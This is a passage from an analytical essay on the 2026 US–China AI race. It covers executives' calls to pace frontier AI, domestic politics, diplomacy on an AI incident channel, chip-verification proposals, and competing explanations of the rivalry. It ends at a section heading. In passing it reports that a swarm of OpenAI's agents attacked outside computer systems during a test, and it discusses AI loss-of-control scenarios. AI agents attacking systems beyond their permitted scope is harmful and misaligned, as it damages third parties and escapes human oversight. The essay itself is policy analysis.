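By then, many people inside the companies wanted a way to slow down. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The signers, who later numbered 1,171, thought AI companies might be close to automating their own research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" such work, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

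The signers explained that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had described a similar pressure in 2019, and the signers had felt it themselves. They did not say whether the pressure was stronger between companies or between countries.

Amodei (2026) put more weight on companies, warning in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly speeding up AI research and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems during a test in July. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. On 29 September the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

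On 30 November Amodei called for a federal law that would require developers to assess the risks of each new frontier model, accept outside testing, give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reason: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." States could still go further than the federal rules, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

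Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. More than 100 employees were moving to safety and security work. No incident had forced the delay, so it is a small counterexample to the prediction that competitors will cut corners on safety.

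But Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", given that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other. A company that sees six weeks this way is unlikely to wait a year on its own. He was also measuring the delay against American competitors, including Google DeepMind, which a day earlier had credited its latest model's gains to AI's work on improving itself.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he still wants export controls. In his argument, Anthropic cannot slow down much alone because of its American rivals, while fear of China helps explain why he does not want all American companies to stop.

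Congress could reduce the competitive pressure among American AI companies without China's agreement by making all of them wait. The US–China race framing can therefore do harm even if the companies are mainly racing each other, because it is an argument against a law that would let them slow down together.

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Brockman had helped launch Leading the Future fifteen months earlier. He may have changed his mind, or he may oppose rules that differ between states but accept limits that also bind his competitors.

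### The response in Washington

Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies were seeking rules that they could afford and smaller ones could not. He argued that the costs are fixed, so they weigh most on businesses that make many small, specialised models. He does not mention China in the passages that VandeHei and Allen quote. Although he had used DeepSeek to defend deregulation in 2025, he was now objecting mainly on behalf of American start-ups.

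His charge has some merit. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and it would benefit if a law also slowed its competitors. But it had delayed its own model without knowing whether such a law would pass, and Amodei was proposing rules for frontier models, which few small companies build. How much the rules would hurt small companies would depend on which models Congress chose to cover.

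Trump relied on the race more directly. The day after Amodei's September essay, he said "negative forces" were behind the warnings and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). He was less dismissive in a CBS interview broadcast on 8 November. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not put America in "a deep second position" behind China.

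This condition leaves room for some regulation. If the United States was ahead, as Trump had said in September, a rule that delayed it by a few weeks would not leave it far behind. But on 19 November he again warned against robust regulation that would "stifle" the industry (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026). Congress had passed no new AI safety law by early December. Fear of China may have contributed, but Congress had very little time to pass anything in eleven weeks around an election.

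### China's own rules

Trump also told CBS that China had no such restrictions on AI. In fact, it has regulated public chatbots since August 2023. Their providers must file details of their algorithms, undergo security assessments and keep the output in line with "core socialist values".

Abiri nevertheless sees a milder version of the Regulation Sacrifice in China. Between the draft and final rules, officials dropped a general licensing requirement and a clause requiring AI output to be true. The final rules also covered only services offered to the public. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

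China also had domestic reasons to relax the draft. Its economy was weak after the pandemic, its government was trying to win back technology companies after a long crackdown, and no developer could guarantee that a chatbot would always tell the truth. Abiri acknowledges that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial, because Chinese officials do not debate policy in public.

The Chinese rules are meant more to maintain political control than to prevent the loss of control of AI that worries Amodei, so they are not a model for the law he wants. But they place duties on developers before a product reaches the public, and Chinese companies narrowed the gap with American ones while following the rules.

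## What have summits and talks achieved?

If the United States and China face a security dilemma over AI, they should find it much easier to reach agreements under which each would lose little if the other cheated. A country that kept a promise to stop at a certain level of AI would fall behind if the other broke it, whereas a country that kept a promise to warn of accidents would be no worse off than before if the other stayed silent. A severe dilemma should therefore prevent limits on AI but leave room for hotlines, shared definitions and other ways to avoid misunderstanding. The diplomatic record since 2023 fits this prediction quite well, but another possible explanation is that one or both governments did not want limits.

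### From Bletchley to the Paris Call

The British government held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, shared the stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, whose department had tightened its chip controls two weeks earlier. The two governments agreed that AI was dangerous despite their dispute over chips. But the summit's most practical result, a plan for governments to help test new models before release, came from a smaller meeting on the second day that China did not join.

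Six months later in Seoul, the United States signed both of the governments' main texts and China signed neither. The firmest promise there came from sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu. They agreed to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. A Chinese company thus accepted a kind of limit alongside its American rivals, but the promise was voluntary and each company set its own threshold.

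At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that contained little about catastrophic risk. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. At the Delhi summit a year later, the United States, China and more than 80 other countries signed a declaration of voluntary measures. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

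President Macron of France tried working with a smaller group in November 2026 through the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (November 2026), six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google and Meta did not sign. The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

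| Meeting or text | United States | China | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Work together to identify the risks of advanced AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Develop shared risk thresholds and safety research |
| Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Spread AI's benefits through voluntary projects |
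| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts about serious incidents |

None of these texts is legally binding. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, did open a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The Biden administration signed it, but China took no part in negotiating it, and governments do not have to apply it to national security.

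Talks on military AI test the security dilemma more directly. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of voluntary principles. The United States and China did not sign. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

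### The United Nations and China's own organisations

In 2024 the UN General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI by consensus. The United States proposed one on safe AI, China proposed one on helping poorer countries use AI, and each co-sponsored the other's. In 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance, neither of which can restrict what a country does. When the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

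On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of UN talks on autonomous weapons, governments agreed to start drafting international rules. They did not decide whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (November 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Two days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year" (November 2026).

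China says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated this on 28 September 2026 and, in the same answer, offered to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

China has also been building its own organisations. Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan for "Winning the Race", Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

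China seeks both cooperation and influence through these projects. Countries with few chips and engineers have good reasons to accept cheap Chinese models and training. But Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) points out that developers who build on those models may also come to rely on Chinese software tools and cloud services. A commentary in the state-run Global Times, quoted by Asia Times, says openly that China will earn a role in shaping AI's "norms, rules and standards of access". None of China's published plans would limit what its developers may build.

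The United States also forms groups, and in November 2026 it signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. When asked about the agreement, Mao Ning of the Chinese foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" circles, according to *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026, in Chinese). China presents its own organisations as open to everyone, but the United States is unlikely to join one based in Shanghai, since it voted against a UN panel of scientists.

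### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

The United States and China have achieved a little more by talking directly. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, a key architect of the chip controls, helped lead the American delegation. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions. The governments issued separate accounts and no joint statement. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) gave the official Chinese description in its headline. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the meeting to "setting up the table".

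That November in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the two countries' clearest joint statement of principle on AI, and neither gave up much by making it. American policy had required a human to make that decision since at least 2022. Each government also has reasons to keep machines from starting a nuclear war by mistake, whatever its rival does. The statement does not provide for inspections and covers only the decision itself. Either side could still use AI to look for the other's submarines or to warn its own leaders of an attack, and a false warning could lead a human to make the wrong decision.

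According to Fudan University, a second round of the Geneva talks was never put on the agenda after Trump took office in 2025. Unofficial contacts continued. More than 30 Chinese and American participants met in Dubai that November for the 13th round of a series, according to CISS (2025), a security research centre at Tsinghua University. They worked through specific scenarios and compared what each side meant by terms related to "loss of control". Such meetings cannot commit either government, but they can work out terms for officials to use if they later try to write an agreement.

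Trump and Xi revived the official talks in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported China's confirmation on 19 May, four days after Trump left. Opinions about the talks' importance differed widely. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, counted the planned "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. But Harding's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) summarises the outcomes each government announced, and AI is not among them. CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026) describes "how little progress" the two sides had made on AI and export controls.

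Bessent said the protocol would help ensure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". The Fudan researchers observe that this shifts the subject from the two countries' military competition to a threat they share, such as terrorists or criminals using AI to attack banks. It was a sensible place to start because both governments would benefit and neither would have to slow down its own companies.

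### The channel for AI incidents

Security experts in both the US and China wanted a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026). If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, for example, the government that owned the network might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked. The experts also proposed red lines around nuclear systems and human control over serious cyberattacks.

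Just after meeting the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, Bessent said in New York on 20 September 2026 that the United States had proposed a hotline, or "notification mechanism", for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*, Associated Press). The talks left out chip export controls, and Beijing did not say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

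Trump and Xi met in Washington four days later. That morning Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). But Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026).

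Within about a day, both governments had announced a channel for AI incidents. They also promised faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Late on 25 September, the White House released a fact sheet describing a "bilateral communication channel" and a dialogue on risks and benefits that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Greer may have spoken before the negotiators had finished, or may not have counted a proposal from the previous weekend as new.

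The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, for AI in general, so the name isn't evidence that either government expects AI that vastly exceeds human abilities.

It remained unclear how much the two sides had settled. A week after the announcement, Axios published an interview with Bessent under the headline *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026), which implied that the United States had not yet made the offer. On 8 October a reporter asked Mao Ning when the dialogue would first meet, and she told him to ask the responsible department, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish a direct channel and that he expected them to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models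 before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

The governments had therefore agreed in principle to warn each other, but had published almost nothing about how. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that officials had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz adds that they had not explained which incidents would count. Nobody has said, for example, whether China should have heard about the attack by OpenAI's agents that July. By early December there was no public sign that the channel was working or that either side had used it.

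Some observers compared the channel for AI incidents to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The two superpowers used that hotline, including during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. China's record is less reassuring. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. A channel for AI incidents will help only if somebody answers and can quickly find out what a Chinese or American company's system has done.

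### "Minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump told NBC that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI, which he often opposed at home. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's renewed call for human control.

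The leaders agreed to keep their trade truce, but made no breakthrough on rare earths or on chips, which Washington had restricted further three days earlier. After three summits in one year, the two governments still had no specific limit on AI, because nobody had defined what a guardrail would restrict.

### Verification

A limit on the most powerful models would be hard to enforce. Each government would need to know how many advanced chips the other had, where they were and what they were doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

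1. Chips in large data centres occasionally record a snapshot of the model weights they hold.
2. The developer keeps records of its data and of each stage of training.
3. Inspectors repeat a few randomly chosen stages and check that they produce the recorded weights.
4. Governments track sales of advanced chips, so that nobody can train a model on chips that the inspectors do not know about.

A developer could not explain a snapshot from a secret training run, because it would have no honest records of the training that produced it. But smuggling has already made it impossible to say how many advanced chips China has. Both sides would also have to trust the chips. The Fudan researchers write that China feared tampering and hidden "backdoors" when Washington required H200s to pass through the United States for testing. China would probably be even more suspicious of American chips that recorded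 how their owners used them, and Americans would have the same doubts about records from Chinese chips.

Testing each other's models would raise a different problem, because a rival could use the results of a hacking test to learn what to expect from a model. Bessent's exchange of best practices would avoid this, since the governments could share methods without sharing models or results. They would still have to agree on what to test. Before the September talks, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the governments to settle only basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

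States can alert each other to accidents without inspectors, but a government that receives an alert has to decide whether to believe it, because a state could pass off a deliberate attack as a malfunction.

No public account, however, shows that either government proposed a specific limit in 2026 on how powerful AI could become, so the difficulty of verifying a limit was not the immediate reason they didn't agree on one. Their failure to agree is therefore only weak evidence of a security dilemma.

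### Distrust

Both sides made trust difficult. In April 2026, shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing, Washington accused Chinese companies of copying American models. It did so again in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists other disputes from the weeks around the Beijing summit, including American sanctions on Chinese satellite companies and refineries, and Beijing's order to companies not to comply with some of the sanctions. Harding reports that members of the American delegation had to throw away anything they had received or bought in China, probably because officials feared espionage.

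Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted in Asia Times, predicted that the September talks would yield "a handful of toothless risk management clauses". He thought Trump was being friendly only to help his party in the November elections, and that Washington's containment strategy would become more obvious after the vote. His first prediction was close to what happened. The evidence for his second is mixed, because Washington announced new chip limits after the elections, but Trump also met Xi again and kept the trade truce.

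### Domestic politics

Trump opposes AI rules at home, so he can hardly promise them to China. Even if he changed his mind, a treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and Congress was moving towards a harder line. In the spring, a House committee advanced a bill to bring allies' controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones. The Cabinet was also divided over a growing scandal about advanced chips that had reached China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China amid tensions* (2026). After the Beijing summit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell the best technology to a country that could copy it and overtake America.

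Xi does not need votes, but the Communist Party has strong reasons to refuse foreign inspectors. Some of the data centres they would want to visit may also serve the army, the police or the censors. Xi can more easily endorse human control of AI, because it fits the Party's insistence on control and does not require China to admit inspectors.

### The wish for an advantage

Each government also hoped to gain something from the talks. Bessent said in May that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI because "we are in the lead". According to Fudan University, he also wanted to build "U.S. values" into rules for AI and then spread them to the rest of the world. Sedensky reports that Trump opposed slowing down because it would help China catch up. China wanted access to chips and a larger say in global rules. The Fudan researchers call chips the most "readily verifiable" test of both sides' sincerity,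 but that test would require a concession only from the United States.

China would resist a limit at current levels because it would preserve America's lead, and a limit that let China catch up first would be just as unwelcome in Washington. Two governments that disagree about who is ahead will also find it hard to agree on where to set a limit, and estimates of the lead varied. According to AsiaOne, the US Commerce Department put one leading Chinese model about eight months behind the best models in 2026, while the head of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, said he would not be surprised if Chinese developers took the lead by the end of 2026 or in 2027.

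## Did circumstances or particular people produce the race?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe called a risk structural if changing one agent's behaviour would leave it about the same. Whether the AI race fits that description depends on what caused it. Some writers think AI's properties would push any two powerful states into a security dilemma. Some think the United States and China were already rivals, and AI gave them one more thing to compete over. Others blame the advocates and officials who made AI a security issue, or companies that present their race with each other as a national contest.

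If the technology or the older rivalry is mainly responsible for the race, other people in the same jobs would probably have done much the same, but events could have gone quite differently if advocates, officials or companies are responsible.

### AI's own properties

In his last book, the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and his co-authors, including Eric Schmidt, assumed that AGI would out-think and out-fight humans. They expected states to rush to get it first, and warned that "a security dilemma of existential nature awaits". Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, quotes the passage to attack it.

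Their argument would apply to any two countries that could build AGI, whether or not they were already rivals. Späth thinks only the United States and China can compete at that level. He calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for those two countries, like an election in which the leading candidate wins the seat and everyone else gets nothing.

This explanation holds only if a lead in AI is decisive, or if governments at least believe it is. According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Chinese laboratories would probably be close behind if American ones reached superintelligence. The United States might then lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb.

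Lindsay, who teaches international affairs at Georgia Tech, objects that Kissinger and his co-authors contradict themselves by expecting AI both to determine the world's order and to destabilise it indiscriminately, and that one can derive any conclusion from contradictory premises. Lindsay also puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at about zero, although Rendall and colleagues note that many experts now expect it within a decade.

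A weaker version of the explanation does not depend on AGI. Governments cannot easily tell defensive AI from offensive AI, and on Jervis's account that difficulty alone makes a security dilemma worse.

### An older rivalry

Realists hold that states compete for power and security because no authority above them will protect them. Classical realists put much of the blame on human nature. Kenneth Waltz and other structural realists blame the lack of a higher authority, which they call anarchy. Los Angeles Review of Books' *Addressing the China Challenge* compares states in this theory to billiard balls, which come in different colours but respond to a blow in much the same way. On that view, a president's opinions and a lobbyist's budget matter little.

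John Mearsheimer applied this reasoning to China in 2014, long before chatbots became popular. He forecast in *Can China Rise Peacefully?* that great-power politics would return in full force if China kept growing rapidly. In *The Inevitable Rivalry* (2021), he called population and wealth the main building blocks of military power. When the Cold War ended, China was poor, but its population was almost five times America's and its government had begun to reform the economy. If Mearsheimer is right, the two countries would be rivals even without modern AI.

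Graham Allison of Harvard similarly argued from history that war becomes likely when a rising power threatens to displace the leading one, a pattern he called the Thucydides trap. According to He and Heeks, prominent politicians in Washington endorsed the idea, although other scholars found flaws in how Allison chose his cases. Officials who believe in the trap have a reason to prepare for conflict, so the theory can add to the rivalry.

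### Wendt's objection to realism

Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is what States Make of it*, accepted that states compete but denied that anarchy makes them do so. We cannot tell which states will be friends just from knowing how strong each one is. Soviet missiles alarmed Americans, but British ones did not. American military power means something different to Canada than to Cuba, though both are much weaker neighbours.

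Wendt thought states learn whom to fear from how they treat each other over time. He concluded that self-help, in which each state relies on itself for security, is an institution that states created and could in principle change.

In defence of realism, Fiammenghi argues that Waltz never assumed all states were aggressive. Other states constrain a government whatever its own character, unless they are all pacifists, so a peaceful government cannot just stop worrying about them. The realist Stephen Walt thought that states respond to threats, which depend on distance and perceived intentions as well as power. According to notes from MIT Seminar XXI, a programme for American national security officials, this is why Britain in 1939 feared Germany and saw the United States as a potential ally.

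If China's size made the older rivalry between the US and China inevitable, diplomacy could not have prevented it. But if that rivalry grew out of particular disputes over trade, spying and Taiwan, people produced it too, though earlier and for reasons that had little to do with AI.

### Advocates and officials

Scholars in Copenhagen developed securitisation theory in the 1990s to describe how an issue becomes a matter of security. An official's warning can justify exceptional measures only if an audience accepts it. The process can work the same way whether or not the threat is real, so proof that officials securitised AI would not show that they were wrong. Lindsay uses "securitisation" more harshly, to mean the hyping of threats by people who gain from them, such as defence contractors who warn of a Chinese victory.

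A review by He and Heeks covered 62 academic works on the phrase "AI cold war" and major policy documents that used it. They traced the phrase to an October 2018 article in Wired. Writers who accepted it pointed to AI's military uses and to growing military investment. Critics answered that China was further behind than the phrase suggests, and one counted 61 notable American models to China's 15. Critics also said that the phrase served technology companies and made research cooperation harder.

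The review also cites a scholar who argues that China's central government presented AI as a security issue to mobilise local officials, companies and the public. Others think American rhetoric contributed to this. Because He and Heeks searched for only one phrase, their review can show how people argue about an AI cold war, but not whether such talk changed any government's decision.

### Companies

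Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued in The Wire China that the race to AGI is between American companies, which use China to justify it. Transformer gives the example of the investor Marc Andreessen, who opposed AI safety regulation in an essay that called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, sees two races, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. He compares the companies to the five mafia families in *The Godfather*, fighting over a new market that no regulator can control. He thinks the superpowers' race is also real, and that easing it would reduce the companies' need to behave so ruthlessly. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see no Chinese race to AGI for a deal between governments to stop, so their account suggests starting with the companies.

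### What each explanation predicts

The explanations overlap, so evidence will rarely rule one out completely. In their simplest forms, though, they lead one to expect different things:

| | AI's own properties | Older rivalry | Advocates and officials | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New president** | Framing and policy both last | Framing and policy both last | Policy changes with the people | Framing lasts while it is useful; policy follows company interests |
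| **US measures against China** | Follow rapid AI progress | Begin before it | Follow a campaign of warnings | Follow competition between AI companies |
| **The 2022 chip rule** | Follows a big advance in AI | Follows earlier restrictions | Follows the advocates into office | Follows lobbying by companies that gain from it |
| **Allies with strong AI** | Fear each other | Do not fear each other | Fear each other only if somebody raises the alarm | Compete for business |
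| **Lobbying on major decisions** | Usually fails | Usually fails | Can succeed | Often succeeds |

### Changes of president

The framing lasted through two changes of president. In December 2017 the first Trump administration called China a "strategic competitor" in its National Security Strategy. According to He and Heeks, strategic competition has been the standard language of both parties since then. The Biden administration saw China as "the most serious long-term challenge to the international order". In July 2025 Trump's officials published their plan for winning the race. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, criticises them for treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor".

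The policy changed more. Biden kept Trump's restrictions on Huawei and added the chip controls. Trump then dropped Biden's diffusion rule and allowed sales of the H200 to China, but later tightened the rules on rented chips. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke noticed in 2025 that Trump's officials seemed more sceptical about AGI than Biden's and cared more about keeping American technology dominant abroad. Rendall and colleagues infer from the loosening of chip controls that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

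Either AI's own properties or the older US–China rivalry would explain why the framing lasted, so its survival does not show which mattered more. That survival is, however, strong evidence against the idea that one administration's officials kept the framing going. The changes in policy support the explanations that centre on people, but only moderately, because the ban on selling China the newest chips outlasted the officials who designed it.

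### Which came first?

Much of the hostility between the United States and China came before the AI boom. According to He and Heeks, Washington turned from economic engagement with China towards balancing against it with President Obama's "Pivot to Asia" in 2011. The National Security Strategy of 2017 and the restrictions on Huawei in 2019 and 2020 also preceded ChatGPT.

AI was already improving quickly by some measures, and AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol in 2016. The 2017 National Security Strategy mentioned AI, but only as one of several important technologies, and its complaints about China mostly concerned trade, stolen intellectual property and military power. Washington's case against Huawei was about telephone networks and sanctions on Iran. This is strong evidence that the older rivalry was the cause, because AI can hardly explain policies that had so little to do with it.

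The chip rule came out on 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT, so neither public excitement about chatbots nor the companies' later lobbying about AGI can have caused it. Nvidia also lost sales because of the rule. Both facts count strongly against the idea that AI companies started the restrictions.

The rule is only weak evidence against the view that AI's own properties caused the race, because the officials who designed it had followed AI research for years and may have seen a danger before the public did. Its timing best fits the explanation centred on officials, since they acted soon after gaining office, when few voters were thinking about AI. But Washington had already cut off Huawei's supply of advanced chips, so the rule also looks like a further step in an existing rivalry. It is therefore only moderate evidence that these officials produced the race.

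### How allies see each other's AI

The United States and its allies fear China's AI but generally not each other's. They would be expected to fear both if a lead in AI threatened every country without one. Washington has not tried to hold back British or French developers, and the Biden administration gave Britain, France, Japan and South Korea favoured treatment under the diffusion rule.

Some American allies worry about depending on the United States, but they do not expect it to attack them. Poland and Israel were outside the favoured group. South Korea's chief presidential adviser on AI wants "sovereign AI", and presents it as a model for other countries wary of both superpowers. Japan and South Korea were reluctant to support American export controls fully, according to He and Heeks.

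This is what we would expect from Wendt's missile example, and it fits Walt's version of realism equally well. It is moderate evidence that the older rivalry explains the race better than AI's own properties do. The evidence would be stronger if an ally had caught up with the United States in AI. Ferguson calls the French company Mistral Europe's only real AI company, and notes that its best model ranked 114th on one leaderboard in 2026. Americans may be calm about French AI only because it is behind. China is the only country that is both a rival of the United States and close to it in AI, so nobody can say for certain whether the rivalry or the closeness worries Washington more.

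### When lobbying worked

Lobbying very probably reversed a major decision. After months of pressure from Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration allowed sales of the company's H20 chips, and then its H200 chips, to China. A strict realist would not expect a state to let its main rival buy the means to catch up because a company lobbied for it. The reversal is strong evidence that particular people can change the policy, even though Trump may also have wanted a better trade deal with Xi.

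Nvidia and the makers of chipmaking equipment failed to stop Biden's controls, and Nvidia later lobbied to loosen the restrictions. Commercial pressure therefore explains the exceptions to the controls much better than the controls themselves.

One adviser may have delayed a safety measure. According to a Politico report that Ferguson cites, the White House postponed an executive order on 21 May 2026 because the adviser David Sacks opposed it. The order would have let developers submit advanced models to federal agencies for review before release. Trump gave the race as his reason, telling reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful new models for a voluntary review 30 days before release. He might have signed the first version if Sacks had not opposed it. But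 that version was voluntary too, so the delay is weaker evidence of individual influence than the chip sales are.

The company explanation does not easily explain the events of that autumn. Amodei and Altman both called for a slower pace, and Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins". If the framing depended mainly on the companies, it would probably have weakened when some of their most prominent leaders wanted to slow down. However, not all the company leaders had changed their minds. Rendall and colleagues quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who in August had praised "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Amodei also still wanted export controls.

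### How talk could start a race

Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that only Washington seemed to be promoting the story of a race to superintelligence. They did not see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgement that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. Their fear is that the story could come true in four steps:

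1. American officials come to believe that China is racing.
2. They restrict China's access to chips and speed up American AI.
3. Chinese leaders conclude that the United States wants to dominate them.
4. They begin to race for superintelligence themselves.

Good evidence supports the first two steps, although the officials behind the 2022 rule also had military reasons for it. The third is plausible. Chinese military writers feared falling behind even before the chip controls, and Ferguson considers Beijing's insecurity rational. He cites Chen Yixin, the head of China's state security ministry, who called for "special protection of national strategic assets" and more work on the risks of frontier technologies. Chinese officials can also read what American companies publish, such as Anthropic's May 2026 call for policymakers to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

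The fourth step had not visibly happened by December 2026. Beijing had mostly responded with mineral controls and a push for self-reliance, even when that meant keeping most H200s out of mainland China. The account by Rendall and colleagues is therefore still a warning about what might happen. Ferguson fears instead that China will act before its position gets worse, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports, which would give it control over TSMC. American alarm could then lead to a conflict even if China never joined a race to superintelligence.

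Rendall and colleagues want the United States to share its research on AI safety, even without an agreement. During the Cold War it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research would also signal that the United States did not want a race. If the older rivalry is the cause of the race, China might accept the help and compete as hard as before. The United States would still benefit, since no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI.

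### The missile gap

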